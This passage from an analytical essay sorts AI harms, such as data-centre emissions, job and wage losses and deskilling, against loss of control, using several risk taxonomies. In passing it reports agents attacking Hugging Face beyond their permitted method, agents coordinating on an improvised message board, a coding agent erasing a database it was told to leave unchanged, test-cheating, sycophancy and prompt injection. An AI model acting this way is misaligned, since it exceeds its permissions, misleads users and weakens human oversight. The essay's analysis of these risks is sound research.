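Rising consumption alone does not prove that AI has reached the extreme case. Demand might have grown anyway, and proof would require an estimate of how much AI people would have used without the gains in energy efficiency. But a large rebound is plausible, because agents that work for hours would have been too expensive for most purposes at the per-step prices of a few years ago. Schön and colleagues add that companies competing for growth tend to put their savings into larger models and new markets. They recommend pairing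 efficiency with "sufficiency", which means asking whether a task needs a large model, or any model, before making the model cheaper to run.

### Harm from what people do with the system

Schön and colleagues use "direct footprint" to mean the electricity, water, mining and waste involved in making and running the machines. They distinguish this from systemic environmental risk, which arises when AI becomes part of farming, industry, transport or government and changes what those sectors do. This is a third meaning of "systemic", distinct from those in the International AI Safety Report and EU law.

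An oil company might use AI to find deposits and lower the cost of drilling. The software might use little electricity, but if cheaper drilling brings more oil to market, burning that oil could produce many times more emissions than running the software. The data centre's accounts would include none of the emissions from the oil. Schön and colleagues analyse such cases in three layers. Structural conditions, such as concentrated corporate power and weak regulation, make harm more likely. Amplifying mechanisms then spread it, including the rebound effect and path dependency, in which an industry builds itself around a technology and finds it hard to go back. The last layer is the visible damage, such as depleted resources or the loss of local knowledge about how to manage land.

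The framework is more useful for identifying risks than for measuring them. It draws on a literature review and interviews with six experts, two each on agriculture, oil and gas, and waste management. The interviews are meant to illustrate problems, not to show how common they are. The researchers also deliberately looked for risks, but AI can bring benefits through the same indirect route. The IEA estimates that established uses of AI, such as optimising factories, could save more than 13 exajoules of energy in 2035 if companies overcome the barriers to adopting them. That is about 3,600 TWh, nearly four times the electricity that all data centres are projected to use in 2030. However, extra economic growth from AI could raise world energy demand by 1% to 4%.

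Both indirect effects could be larger than the direct one, and nobody knows which of the two will be greater. People can measure the direct footprint with a meter, which is a reason to be confident about its size but not to think it matters most. Responsibility is also harder to assign for indirect effects. Even if someone could show that AI had raised oil production, it would be difficult to say how much of the increase was due to one model or company.

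### Jobs lost and jobs never offered

Economists who study employment have a similar attribution problem, and several different harms are called job loss. A firm may dismiss people whose work an AI system has taken over, which is known as displacement. It may instead not replace people who leave, so the loss falls on job seekers who never see those posts advertised. Or it may keep its staff and pay them less.

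Mass displacement of workers had not shown up in the United States by late 2026. *The AI layoff wave never arrived in 2026* (Lichtenberg, 2026) describes the country's job market as "low-hire, low-fire", a condition Goldman Sachs expected to last another year. Missing hires are harder to see than layoffs because employers don't announce them. One way to look for them is to compare employment with what it would have been if an earlier trend had continued.

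*1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026) describes a November 2026 analysis of white-collar employment by the Burning Glass Institute, a labour-market research group, and RAISE US, which a former commerce secretary co-founded. If white-collar employment had kept growing as it did from 2005 to 2019, there would have been about 33.4 million such jobs. There were about 31.9 million, a gap of 1.5 million. White-collar employment had fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy added 4.4 million jobs.

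A gap of this kind measures the distance from a trend, and AI is only one possible reason for it. The researchers also name higher interest rates and the reversal of the pandemic hiring boom. Their figures on job advertisements come closer to isolating AI's effect. In industries that use AI widely, the share of postings for entry-level jobs was 3% to 8% below its average since 2021, while across the broader economy it had barely moved. Even so, if the industries that adopted AI fastest had also hired most heavily during the pandemic, some of that shortfall would be due to the reversal of the boom rather than to AI.

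Studies of new graduates appear to disagree. *Graduating into Disruption* (2026), a working paper from the US Census Bureau, compared graduates by how exposed their field of study was to AI. For the most exposed, employment after graduation fell by 5 percentage points and earnings by 13%, partly because more of them went into lower-paying sectors. Comparing fields can rule out a general slowdown as the cause, but not a slump in the industries those graduates usually enter.

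Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, found little effect on unemployment. They used the monthly household survey behind the official US unemployment rate to study June, July and August 2026, the first summer in which they thought AI use at work might be widespread enough to matter. They compared the change in recent graduates' unemployment with the changes among older graduates and among young people without degrees, a method called difference-in-differences that removes whatever affected all the groups alike. Recent graduates' unemployment did not rise significantly relative to either group. The rate was nearly two percentage points higher when it included people who wanted a job but did not count as unemployed, but it still showed no significant increase that summer.

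Both results could be true. A graduate who settles for a worse job earns less but is not unemployed, and a fall among the most exposed fields can disappear in an average over all graduates. Three months of survey data also include few recent graduates, so a modest rise in unemployment could go undetected. Fairlie and Wu found some sign of higher unemployment in occupations where people can work remotely. AI could explain this, but so could employers moving remote jobs abroad. Their study is good evidence against a sudden surge in graduate unemployment, but it does not show that AI has had no effect on young workers.

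### The case of call centres

Call centres offer a narrower test, since chatbots directly do the work of answering customers' questions. *After a Decade of Growth, Global Call Center Employment Is Shrinking*, published by the workforce data firm Revelio Labs in October 2026, puts the number of call-centre workers worldwide at 5.3% below its December 2023 peak. Of the 70 quarterly readings since 2009, only the latest eight showed a fall from a year earlier. The decline began in rich countries.

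Revelio Labs compared employment in call centres in middle-income countries with other office and administrative employment there. Both grew together until OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022. After that, call-centre employment stalled or shrank while other white-collar employment kept growing. The timing alone would be weak evidence that AI was the cause, but the comparison makes AI a likely cause and a general downturn an unlikely one. It cannot rule out other changes specific to the industry. For example, the call-centre company TP has a savings programme that combines AI with ordinary cost-cutting, and headcounts cannot separate their effects.

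The Straits Times' *AI was supposed to kill this industry* (2026) reported that the Philippine outsourcing industry employed about 1.9 million people in 2025 and was still growing. That industry includes IT and back-office services as well as call centres, so its total can rise while some of its jobs disappear. AI may also move work to the Philippines from richer countries. The economist Emma Harrington told Fortune (2026) that when language passes more easily between countries, so does labour. An earlier study found that automatic translation of eBay listings increased international exports by 17.5%. In a more welcome version of the Jevons paradox, a technology that makes each worker more productive can increase the demand for workers. People in richer countries could still lose their jobs if the work moved abroad.

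People who leave call centres in middle-income countries often do not move into the kinds of office work that are growing. According to Revelio Labs, only 10.8% of those who change jobs move into technical support, customer success, or software and data, where median pay is 7% to 13% higher. Half go to other customer service, sales or office jobs, usually for lower pay.

### Pay and the people who label data

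Workers who stay in their jobs can also face lower pay. *The Impact of AI on the U.S. Labor Market* (Edlich and Slok, 2026), a paper from the investment firm Apollo Global Management, studied 321 occupations from 2015 to 2025. It measured exposure to AI by how people used Anthropic's Claude models, whereas most earlier research relied on judgements of what AI could do in theory. After 2023, real wage growth in highly exposed occupations fell by 6.7% relative to the others, with no detectable change in employment. The fall was 10.7% for the lowest-paid quarter of occupations, while the best-paid showed no significant effect.

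Edlich and Slok conclude that firms are keeping the gains from AI by holding down wages. The data are consistent with that, but wages in some service occupations had risen unusually fast after the pandemic, and a return to normal would produce similar data. Use of one company's models may also poorly reflect AI use in jobs done mostly away from a computer. Pay is only one part of job quality, and the paper does not measure the others, such as workload, surveillance or control over one's own work.

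Other workers suffer harm before a system is released. Developers train models partly on data from people who tag images, rate answers and mark text as acceptable or not. In January 2023 Billy Perrigo reported in Time magazine that Sama, a contractor for OpenAI, had paid workers in Kenya between about $1.32 and $2 an hour to label passages describing sexual abuse, murder and torture. Their labels helped train a filter to keep such material out of ChatGPT. Four workers told Perrigo that the job had left them mentally scarred and that the counselling they were offered did not help. Sama disputed parts of the account, including how many passages workers had to read in a shift.

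Four interviews at one contractor cannot show how common such conditions are, and the work took place in 2021 and early 2022. The case matters because the workers' labels were meant to help make a system behave as its developer intended, so their distress came from work on a safety measure.

### Who pays, and why obedience does not help

Emissions are a clear example of an externality, since nobody compensates the people who live downwind of a power station or on a coast that floods more often. Schön and colleagues argue that distance makes the harm more likely to continue, because decision-makers live mostly in rich countries and seldom see the damage, much of which occurs in poorer ones.

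Most economists would describe a lost job as a distributional effect, meaning one that concerns who gains and who loses. The employer saves a wage, customers may get a lower price, and the worker loses an income. Total output can rise even as the worker becomes poorer. Similarly, a new data centre can raise its neighbours' electricity bills where supply is tight, or lower them where it spreads the cost of an underused grid over more customers. Kauf compared US states and several countries from 2019 to 2024 and found that prices did not necessarily rise where demand grew. Whether households pay for new power lines can depend on how regulators divide the cost.

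A firm that trains a beginner bears the cost, but the beginner may later take those skills to a competitor. If AI can do beginners' work, each firm saves money by not hiring them, but all firms may later face a shortage of experienced workers. Data labellers agree to the terms of their work but have little power to refuse them. Their families and public health services may also bear part of the cost of the psychological damage the work causes.

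None of these effects, including emissions, depends on whether the AI system follows instructions. A disobedient agent can waste some electricity, as OpenAI's agents did when they spent days on tasks that many of them could not complete. A better-behaved agent would avoid that waste, but reliability would also encourage people to use more AI. If a company could trust its agent completely, it could dismiss the person who checks the agent's work and run a hundred more agents. Some researchers fear that people who lose their place in the economy in this way will also lose political influence.

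A developer could instruct a system to use less energy, or an employer could tell it to leave certain work to people, and an obedient system would comply. But the people in charge of the system decide whether to give such instructions, and they usually gain from running it. People who live near the power station that supplies it, or who are applying for jobs it has eliminated, have no way to instruct it.

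## Sorting harms by their cause

One way to sort harms is to ask whether they would still have happened if the system had done exactly what people told it to do. If not, the harm came from a departure from instructions, as when an agent broke into a company's computers. If so, the cause lies in what people asked for, or in their decision to run the system at all. Harm to the neighbours of a gas-fired power station is of this second kind, because a more obedient agent would not prevent it.

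The usual classifications imply this test. Bengio and colleagues define a malfunction as a system's failure to operate as its developer or user intended, so blaming a harm on a malfunction means comparing what happened with what a working system would have done. *Clarifications about structural risk from AI*, an essay that the policy researcher Jess Whittlestone collaborated on, adds that technology can do harm while behaving as intended, as fossil fuels do to the climate.

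Lawyers use a similar test when they ask whether a loss would have happened but for someone's act. Both tests can identify more than one cause. OpenAI's agents would not have attacked Hugging Face if they had kept to the permitted method, or if OpenAI had not restarted its tests in early July. A departure from instructions can therefore be one of several necessary causes of a harm, and finding it does not settle who is to blame.

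The test is useful only if "told" refers to what a person asked for, not to the code or reward meant to carry out the request. Every faulty program follows its code exactly. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) attributes NASA's loss of the Mariner 1 spacecraft in 1962 to a single missing hyphen, and that program, too, did what its code specified. Judged by what a person asked for, OpenAI's software-copying agent disobeyed, even though its reward favoured the copying.

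Whether a system obeys its instructions does not separate deployment costs from misuse. A chatbot that writes scam messages for a fraudster follows orders, and so does the software in a data centre. A harm that would occur even if the system obeyed perfectly is misuse if somebody used the system in order to cause it, and usually a deployment cost if nobody wanted it.

### Malfunctions, malicious use and systemic risks

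The categories that Bengio and colleagues use in the International AI Safety Report roughly match these two questions. Malicious use covers crime using AI-generated content, manipulation, cyberattacks, and biological and chemical weapons. Malfunctions cover loss of control and unreliable systems, such as those that fabricate information or write flawed code. Systemic risks include risks to the labour market and to human autonomy, meaning people's ability to form their own beliefs and goals and act on them.

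They define systemic risks in two slightly different ways. In the introduction, these risks result from the widespread deployment of highly capable AI across society and the economy. In the glossary, they arise from the way AI changes behaviour, organisations or social structures, "rather than directly from AI capabilities". Lost call-centre jobs fit both definitions. A data centre's emissions fit the first, since more deployment uses more electricity, but they fit the second awkwardly, because a power station emits carbon dioxide whether or not people change their habits. The 2025 edition, which still covered environmental harm, nevertheless treated it as a systemic risk.

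Loss of control also falls into more than one category. The chapter on malfunctions covers active loss of control, in which AI systems themselves undermine human oversight. In passive loss of control, people rely on AI for so many decisions that they no longer steer the outcome, which could happen even if every system involved follows its instructions. Bengio and colleagues discuss similar scenarios under human autonomy, among the systemic risks.

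Active loss of control does not require disobedience either. Bengio and colleagues point out that somebody might design or instruct a system to undermine human control. If that person meant harm, the case would be malicious use by the report's definition, although the report discusses it in its chapter on malfunctions. But the person might instead believe that people should have less control over AI, or might have grown attached to a system and want to free it. Those cases would be neither malicious use nor malfunctions. They are hard to classify because loss of control is an outcome, while the report's three categories are kinds of cause.

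### Accidents, misuse and structure

Before 2019, people commonly divided AI risks into accidents and misuse. Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019), in *Thinking About Risks From AI*, argued that this division draws attention to the last step before a harm, either a person misusing the technology or a system behaving in an unintended way. They proposed also considering how technology changes the situation in which people make decisions, which they called a structural perspective. Their example was the European railway system before the First World War, whose interlocking timetables forced governments to mobilise quickly and completely or not at all. Some historians think this helped to cause the war and widen it, even though the trains ran as intended and nobody had to misuse them.

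The perspectives differ in what they assume somebody could have changed. For misuse, it is the malicious person's motives or access to the technology, and for an accident, it is an engineer's care or competence. Zwetsloot and Dafoe call a risk structural when changing any one person's behaviour would not change the risk much. They compare it to an avalanche, where asking why the slope became so steep may be more useful than asking what set off the slide.

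Zwetsloot and Dafoe's counterfactual changes what a person does, whereas the obedience test changes what the system does, and the two can give different results. A gas-fired data centre would still produce emissions however well its software behaved, but those emissions are not structural in their sense if the operator could have built it beside a wind farm. The whole industry's emissions fit their definition better, because if one company refused to use gas and had to wait years for a grid connection, its customers might go to a competitor that used gas.

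Zwetsloot and Dafoe also looked at the reverse influence, of incentives on failures. In 2018 a self-driving Uber car killed a pedestrian. Commentators at first blamed its vision system, but investigators found that the car had detected the victim early enough for emergency braking to prevent the crash. Engineers had switched the emergency brake off because they feared that an oversensitive car would look bad next to competitors' vehicles. They also wanted to impress a new chief executive who was reportedly considering cuts to their unit. The harm remains under the obedience test because the engineers had set the car up not to brake, although most people would call the crash an accident.

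*Clarifications about structural risk from AI* concludes that structure is a way of looking at risks, not a separate category of risk. An accident can have structural causes, as the Uber crash did, so it makes little sense to ask what percentage of AI risk is structural. One commenter on the essay objected to calling the crash an accident, because the engineers must have realised that their decision would probably make the car less safe. The commenter preferred the grades that lawyers use: intent, oblique intent (a known side effect), recklessness, negligence, and true accident, which nobody could have been expected to foresee.

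Those grades describe deployment costs better than "unintended" does. The operator of a gas-fired data centre does not want to emit carbon dioxide but knows that running the servers will do so, which is oblique intent. An employer who replaces call-centre staff with a chatbot is in much the same position. When a system departs from its instructions, the grade depends on what the developer knew. In a similar argument under the post *Why I hate the accident vs misuse AI x-risk dichotomy* ("x-risk" is short for existential risk), the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah replied that calling a product failure an accident does not excuse anyone, since people call the Boeing 737 MAX crashes accidents and still blame Boeing. Shah thought "structural" was the word that suggested nobody in particular had done wrong.

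### The MIT Repository's two taxonomies

The MIT AI Risk Repository deals with the mixture of causes and harms by classifying every risk twice. It now contains 1,725 risks from 74 documents, according to *The AI risk repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2026). Each "risk" is a category or subcategory that one of those documents listed, so the same worry can appear many times under different names.

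The first taxonomy is causal and has three parts. Entity records whether a human or an AI system made the decision that led to the harm. Intent records whether the harm was an expected or an unexpected result of pursuing a goal. Timing records whether the harm came before or after deployment. Each part also has an "other" option for mixed or unclear cases. Slattery and colleagues could code 1,480 of the risks this way. The source documents attributed 42% of these risks to AI systems and 38% to humans. They described 35% as intentional and 35% as unintentional, and placed 62% after deployment and 13% before it. These figures reflect what people who write lists of AI risks choose to include, not how often each kind of harm happens.

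The causal taxonomy separates the two standard cases only by entity, with an AI system responsible for a network intrusion and humans for a data centre's emissions. Both harms count as intentional, because the taxonomy's wording covers any expected outcome of pursuing a goal. An agent that breaks into a supplier's network to finish its task produces such an outcome, and the data centre's operator expects the emissions. Timing does not separate the cases either. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during a test, before deployment, and a model causes emissions both in training and in use. Slattery and colleagues acknowledge that the entity category simplifies matters, since many risks come from people and AI systems interacting.

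The second taxonomy sorts risks by type of hazard or harm, into seven domains with 24 subdomains. Slattery and colleagues coded 1,506 risks this way. Environmental harm and "increased inequality and decline in employment quality" are in the sixth domain, socioeconomic and environmental harm. "AI pursuing its own goals in conflict with human goals or values" is in the seventh, AI system safety, failures and limitations. Loss of human agency and autonomy is in the fifth, human-computer interaction, along with overreliance on AI. Someone studying every way people could lose control to AI would therefore have to search at least the fifth and seventh domains.

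The sixth domain also contains competition between AI developers, which the Repository describes as increasing the risk that they release unsafe systems. Such competition is more a cause of harm than a harm, and one of its results would belong in the seventh domain. Slattery and colleagues allow a risk to span several domains but to have only one value for each part of the causal taxonomy.

An earlier version, Slattery, Saeri and colleagues' *The AI Risk Repository* (2024), breaks down by subdomain the 65 documents it covered after a 2025 update. AI pursuing its own goals appeared in 48% of them, inequality and worse jobs in 41%, environmental harm in 38%, and loss of human agency in 33%. Authors as a group have thus paid fairly similar attention to all four, although the average document covered only 8 of the 24 subdomains. The Repository does not estimate likelihood or severity. A later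 expert survey, the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, set out to do so.

*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) describes six risks along seven dimensions instead of assigning each risk to a category. The dimensions include whether harm comes from competence or failure, whether it comes from one AI agent or many, and whether the chain of causes is simple or complex. In sudden loss of control, a single AI system competently does something disastrous. Environmental risk comes from energy-hungry data centres, not from what the models can do. Chin also notes that environmental harm builds up continuously, without a single event that sets it off.

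Chin's account of gradual loss of control links the two concerns directly. The process starts when AI displaces human labour, and people lose their autonomy as a result. Chin cites as a precedent the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, when US share indices fell and rebounded in less than half an hour, briefly erasing almost $1 trillion in market value. One large sell order and the reactions of high-frequency trading programs drove the fall. As far as anyone has shown, most of those programs were trading as their owners had set them up to. The obedience test works badly here because it is applied to one system at a time, and the trouble came from many systems reacting to one another.

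Some of Chin's codings are hard to accept. Chin treats environmental risk as an externality but codes sudden loss of control as "internalized", meaning the harm falls mostly on those involved in the activity. Yet the loss-of-control scenario ends in human extinction, which would also kill people who had never used AI or profited from it. Both risks are externalities by the ordinary definition, so they can't be distinguished by whether they harm outsiders.

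### Eight cases

The table applies the obedience test and the three schemes' definitions to eight cases. None of the schemes classifies these exact cases, and some of the placements are debatable.

| Case | Would the harm remain if the system obeyed? | International AI Safety Report | Accident, misuse or structure | MIT Repository domain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An agent breaks into a network its owner had put off limits | No | Malfunction | Accident | AI system safety |
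| A data centre runs on gas-fired power | Yes | Systemic risk in 2025, out of scope in 2026 | Structure, at the level of the industry | Socioeconomic and environmental |
| A chatbot replaces call-centre workers | Yes | Systemic risk | Structure | Socioeconomic and environmental |
| A fraudster has a chatbot write scam messages | Yes, if the user's orders count; no, if the developer's ban does | Malicious use | Misuse | Malicious actors and misuse |
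| A companion app deepens a user's delusions | Depends on what the developer asked for | Systemic risk or malfunction | Accident or structure | Human-computer interaction |
| An agent obeys too literally | Yes by the letter, no by the meaning | Malfunction | Accident | AI system safety |
| Workers lose skills because they rely on AI | Yes | Systemic risk | Structure | Human-computer interaction |
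| An agent runs a huge unauthorised computation | No, if the machines would otherwise have been off | Malfunction | Accident | AI system safety, and socioeconomic and environmental |

The schemes agree well on the intrusion, the call-centre jobs and the fraud, but the companion app is harder to classify. Suppose a user becomes convinced that strangers are sending him coded messages, and the app agrees with him every night. The app departed from its instructions if the developer had told the model to question such beliefs, but followed them if the developer had told it to be supportive and keep people talking. There may also have been no relevant instruction, only training that rewarded replies people liked. Such training can produce sycophancy, the tendency to flatter or validate users even when this harms them. An outsider who reads the conversations may be unable to tell which happened.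 Bengio and colleagues discuss companion apps under human autonomy, but the case would also meet their definition of a malfunction if the app had departed from its instructions.

Lost skills are a clearer example of harm from deployment. An accountant who lets a reliable AI system check the books for five years may no longer spot an error unaided, and a more reliable system leaves the accountant with less practice. In *Brainrot*, Chalkidis and Søgaard (2026) argue that AI safety research has neglected deskilling and addiction to AI assistants. They searched the titles and abstracts of papers at leading AI conferences for relevant keywords. Of about 18,000 papers from 2025, 10 dealt with threats to thinking or mental health, and none of the papers their search found dealt with deskilling.

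The gap is large, although a keyword search misses work that uses other terms, and psychologists may publish on deskilling elsewhere. Chalkidis and Søgaard suggest several reasons for the gap, including that a violent image is easier to identify than a slow decline over many conversations, and that companies have little commercial reason to encourage people to use their products less. The obedience test suggests another reason. Developers often check each of a model's answers against what the user or the developer's rules called for, and every answer the accountant received could pass that check.

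The test sorts harms by cause and not by kind, as the unauthorised computation shows. Suppose an agent switches on 10 MW of computers without permission and runs them for two days. If they have the same overhead and carbon intensity as the 100 MW data centre, they use 576 MWh and cause about 200 tonnes of emissions. An authorised job of the same size would cause the same emissions, but the first harm results from a departure from instructions and the second is a deployment cost. A carbon tax would apply to both, while an agent that followed its instructions would prevent only the first.

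Even this result depends on how the computers would otherwise have been used. In a busy data centre, other jobs would have been waiting for them and would have used about as much electricity. The agent's disobedience would then have added almost nothing to emissions, and the harm would instead be the delay to other people's work. Anyone applying the test therefore has to say what the obedient system, and everyone around it, would have done.

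### Conflicting and missing instructions

The fraud case can be classified in two ways because both the fraudster and the developer gave the model instructions. The fraudster asked for scam messages, and the developer had probably trained the model to refuse such requests. If the developer's rule takes priority, a model that writes the messages has departed from its instructions, and the harm is partly a malfunction. If the developer had no such rule, the same messages are only misuse. Two companies could therefore release models that produce identical scams, and the company with stricter rules would have more recorded departures from instructions.

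Some conflicts between instructions are easy to resolve because one party has no authority. In a prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in a web page or database, and an agent that reads them may carry them out. An agent that does so has departed from its user's instructions, because the user never agreed to let the attacker direct it. A conflict between two people who both have authority is harder to resolve. If a hospital manager tells an agent to fill every bed and a doctor tells it to keep one free, the agent has to disobey one of them, and the test has no answer until the hospital decides whose instruction comes first.

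More often, the instructions don't mention the harm. The assistant that removed another customer from a gym's waiting list had no instruction about other customers, and the data centre's software has none about carbon dioxide. Whether these systems obeyed depends on whether effects that their instructions don't mention count as permitted. If such effects count as prohibited, both systems departed from their instructions, and so does almost every system that has a side effect.

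One way to fill such gaps is to ask what the person would have said if the system had checked first. The gym user would probably have said no, which makes the removal a departure. The data centre's operator would have said yes, which makes the emissions a deployment cost. This test fits most people's sense of the two cases, but its result depends on the character of the person giving the orders. A more selfish gym user might gladly have taken someone else's place, and the assistant's action would then have been obedient even though the other customer suffered the same loss.

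### Whose intentions count

The customer's interests affect the classification only if alignment covers more people than the one giving orders, and definitions differ on whether it does. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (2026), which compares the risks studied by AI ethics and AI safety, lists AI systems that pursue goals "other than what their designers have intended" among the safety risks. The corresponding subdomain of the MIT Repository includes conflict with ethical standards and with human goals or values, especially those of designers or users. Bengio and colleagues go further, saying that misalignment can mean conflict with the intentions of developers, users, specific communities or society as a whole, depending on the context.

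Their definition of a malfunction mentions only the developer and the user. So if society intends to cut emissions, software that finds oil deposits for a drilling company could be misaligned without malfunctioning. The obedience test suggests instead that the extra emissions are a deployment cost, because the software did what its owner asked. On the broadest definition of misalignment, many deployment costs would also be alignment failures, and the distinction between the two concerns would largely disappear.

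There are good reasons to define alignment broadly. Few people would be reassured by an AI system that was perfectly aligned with a dictator. Developers also act on something like the broad view when they train chatbots to refuse a fraudster's request, since the refusal protects people other than the developer and the user. In that case, changing the model can prevent a harm that comes from following a user's orders.

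The main objection to a broad definition is that society rarely has a single intention. Drivers who want cheap petrol, oil workers and people on a flooding coast want different things from the drilling software, and an engineer can't determine whose wishes count as society's by inspecting the model. A broad definition also makes it harder to see who should act. If a system didn't follow its owner's instructions, its developer needs to correct the training or restrict the system's access. If it did what its owner wanted but harmed everyone else, retraining, a tax or a ban might help, but the owner has less reason to ask for any of them.

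A compromise would be to count society's intentions only where a legislature has written them into law. The drilling software would then be aligned as long as the company kept within its permits. But if the legislature cancelled those permits, the software would become misaligned even though it was running exactly as before.

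## Sorting by severity, permanence and timing

The timing, severity and permanence of a harm can vary independently, whether the harm comes from losing control of an AI system or from deploying one. People who contrast the two often do so by size and date instead of cause, describing loss of control as a future, irreversible catastrophe and deployment costs as present, limited and repairable. But loss of control can also do limited damage today, such as when an agent deletes a company's database and a backup may restore it. Deployment can do permanent damage if a mine that supplies metal for AI chips wipes out a rare frog.

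### "Near-term" and "long-term"

By 2020 many researchers divided work on AI and society into near-term and long-term issues. In *Beyond Near- and Long-Term* (2020), Carina Prunkl and Jess Whittlestone argued that these labels mix four distinctions: capabilities (whether a harm comes from existing systems or much more advanced ones), impact (when society feels the harm), certainty (how well researchers understand it) and extremity (how large it could be). The labels imply that a topic falls at the same end of all four scales, but many topics do not.

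The emissions of a gas-fired data centre come from existing systems through a well-understood process, but much of the resulting warming harms people decades later. The attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents used existing technology, had immediate effects and left detailed records. It was near-term in every sense, although control is usually given as an example of a long-term topic. A takeover by a superintelligent machine is speculative and would need far more advanced systems, but it would be close in time if somebody built such a machine next year.

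Deployment costs also lie largely in the future. If electricity use by AI-focused data centres grows steadily towards the tripling that the IEA expects by 2030, they will use about 1,720 TWh from 2026 to 2030, ten times what they used in 2025. Mass unemployment caused by AI is also a forecast and has not shown up in labour data so far.

### Three degrees of loss of control

Whether loss of control has already happened depends on the definition. Bengio and colleagues count only cases in which people have no clear path to regaining control, as does the Singapore Consensus, a 2025 statement of research priorities in AI safety. The code of practice under the EU's AI Act refers to people losing the ability to "reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". Stix and colleagues point out that a model that cheats on a test could meet this wording, because its user cannot reliably direct it to do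 the task. A coding agent that erased a live database after its user had told it to change nothing could also meet it. Neither case meets the stricter definition, because people regained control easily.

Other definitions include the size of the harm. Scientists who met in Shanghai in 2025 for the International Dialogues on AI Safety described systems operating outside anyone's control and "posing catastrophic and existential risks". If loss of control means this, it is catastrophic by definition, and no incident could be evidence that it is sometimes less severe.

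Stix and colleagues propose grading loss of control along two axes. Severity is how many people an event affects and how badly. Persistence is how hard it is to interrupt the harm, which involves both keeping the system from doing more damage and halting the process it has already started. They use these axes to distinguish three degrees:

- A deviation causes some harm or inconvenience, but people can contain it fairly easily.
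- Bounded loss of control causes great damage or suffering, and people can contain it only with difficulty and perhaps at great cost.
- Strict loss of control is as severe and permanent as an event can be, as when humanity becomes extinct.

Stix and colleagues put the line between a deviation and bounded loss of control at about $1.4 billion in economic damage. They started from a 2011 US government assessment, which treated a cyberattack on data as a national-level event if it cost at least $1 billion, and adjusted that amount for inflation. By this standard, the attack on Hugging Face was a deviation unless its losses exceeded about $1.4 billion.

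Stix and colleagues reviewed 130 works and found 40 scenarios that fitted at least one of four definitions of loss of control. Only 12 gave enough detail to estimate the economic damage. Four of the 12 ended in human extinction, and the least damaging of the rest would cost about $30 billion, so none was small enough to count as a deviation. Extinction may be overrepresented because such a clear outcome makes the damage easy to estimate. Even so, all 12 scenarios were large disasters, while the incidents on record have been small, so the claim that loss of control is catastrophic describes these scenarios much better than it describes the incidents.

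The scheme is weaker on persistence. Stix and colleagues had no separate way to put a dollar figure on it, so they used the same figure for both axes. Every scenario therefore falls on a diagonal line, and their graph cannot show a harm that is severe but easy to stop, or one that is mild but lasts indefinitely. They acknowledge that severity and persistence need not always match.

### Stopping a harm and repairing it

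Persistence in this sense differs from irreversibility. Stix and colleagues compare interrupting a harm to stopping a row of dominoes partway through its fall, which leaves the fallen ones down. A harm can therefore be permanent because people cannot stop it or because they cannot repair the damage it has already done.

The gas-fired data centre is technically easy to stop, because its operator can end the emissions by switching off the servers. The carbon dioxide already in the air will go on warming the climate, much of it for centuries. If a program copied itself onto thousands of computers but did little on each one, people might never find every copy, but they would have little damage to repair.

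Job loss is harder to classify as temporary or permanent. Most people who lose a job find another, but economists who followed American workers after mass layoffs found that many still earned less than similar workers up to 20 years later.

Strict definitions of loss of control exclude cases in which people have a clear way to recover, so whatever meets them is irreversible, or nearly so. It is reasonable to reserve a strong term for extreme events. But comparing "irreversible" loss of control with "repairable" harms from deployment then sets the worst cases of one against ordinary cases of the other. A fair comparison would also use the worst harms from deployment, such as a species lost to mining or a coastline lost to the sea.

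### Decisive and accumulative risk

The most serious claim about severity is that only loss of control could threaten humanity's survival or permanently ruin its prospects. In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2025), the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh argues that two routes lead to that outcome. A decisive risk involves an abrupt, overwhelming event, typically a takeover by a superintelligent system. An accumulative risk builds through many smaller harms that interact and weaken society, until a shock it would once have survived causes an irreversible collapse.

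Kasirzadeh illustrates the accumulative route with a scenario called MISTER, which stands for manipulation, insecurity, surveillance, erosion of trust, economic destabilisation and rights infringement. These harms make one another worse. For example, people who no longer trust official information may ignore instructions during a blackout, and a government that has lost tax revenue may have nobody to repair the grid. In the scenario, attacks on power grids then help push the weakened world into collapse. MISTER does not include environmental damage, though it could weaken a society in the same way.

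Kasirzadeh's argument depends on how quickly societies repair damage. Suppose, for illustration, that AI adds ten units of damage a year and that institutions repair a fifth of all outstanding damage each year. The total will rise towards 50 units and level off, because at that point repairs equal new damage. If the damage weakens the institutions until they can repair only a tenth each year, the total will rise towards 100. A society that collapses at 80 units would survive in the first case but not in the second. Kasirzadeh therefore needs to establish that the harms reduce the capacity to recover from them, and that they do so by enough to matter.

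One objection is that slow harms leave time to respond. Voters can notice that a town's water is running short and demand limits on data centres. Governments can retrain workers or tax the companies that gain. Countries agreed to phase out the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer before the damage became much worse. An AI system that seized power suddenly would leave no time for such corrections, so even if both kinds of harm could end in ruin, people would have more chances to stop the slow kind.

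Time helps only if people notice the harm, agree on a response and still have the power to carry it out. Governments have known about climate change for decades, yet global emissions have kept rising for most of that time. Delayed effects make the problem worse, because people may cause much of the damage before they can see it. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports similar worries among some of the experts surveyed. One feared a "slow burn" of job losses in which falling tax receipts and civil unrest would leave policymakers unable to act. Another thought people might come to depend so heavily on millions of interacting agents that they could not switch them off to find out what had gone wrong. Researchers call this kind of slow loss of human influence gradual disempowerment.

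The objection is therefore a reason to think accumulative collapse is less likely, but it does not rule it out. It also depends on sudden events coming without warning, which is not always true. OpenAI first saw its agents using an improvised message board about six weeks before the agents attacked Hugging Face.

The distinction between decisive and accumulative risk does not match the one between loss of control and deployment costs, because loss of control can also be accumulative. Many small departures from instructions by AI systems could gradually wear down public services, just as lost jobs could. Deployment costs, however, are hard to imagine as a decisive risk, since nobody has described a plausible way for data-centre emissions alone to end civilisation suddenly.

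### What 272 experts expected

Saeri and colleagues put these harms on a common scale. They used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read one another's answers and reasons, and may then revise their own. The 272 experts, from 37 countries, gave their first ratings in September 2025 and could change them in October and November. Of these experts, 214 completed all three rounds. The results appeared in June 2026.

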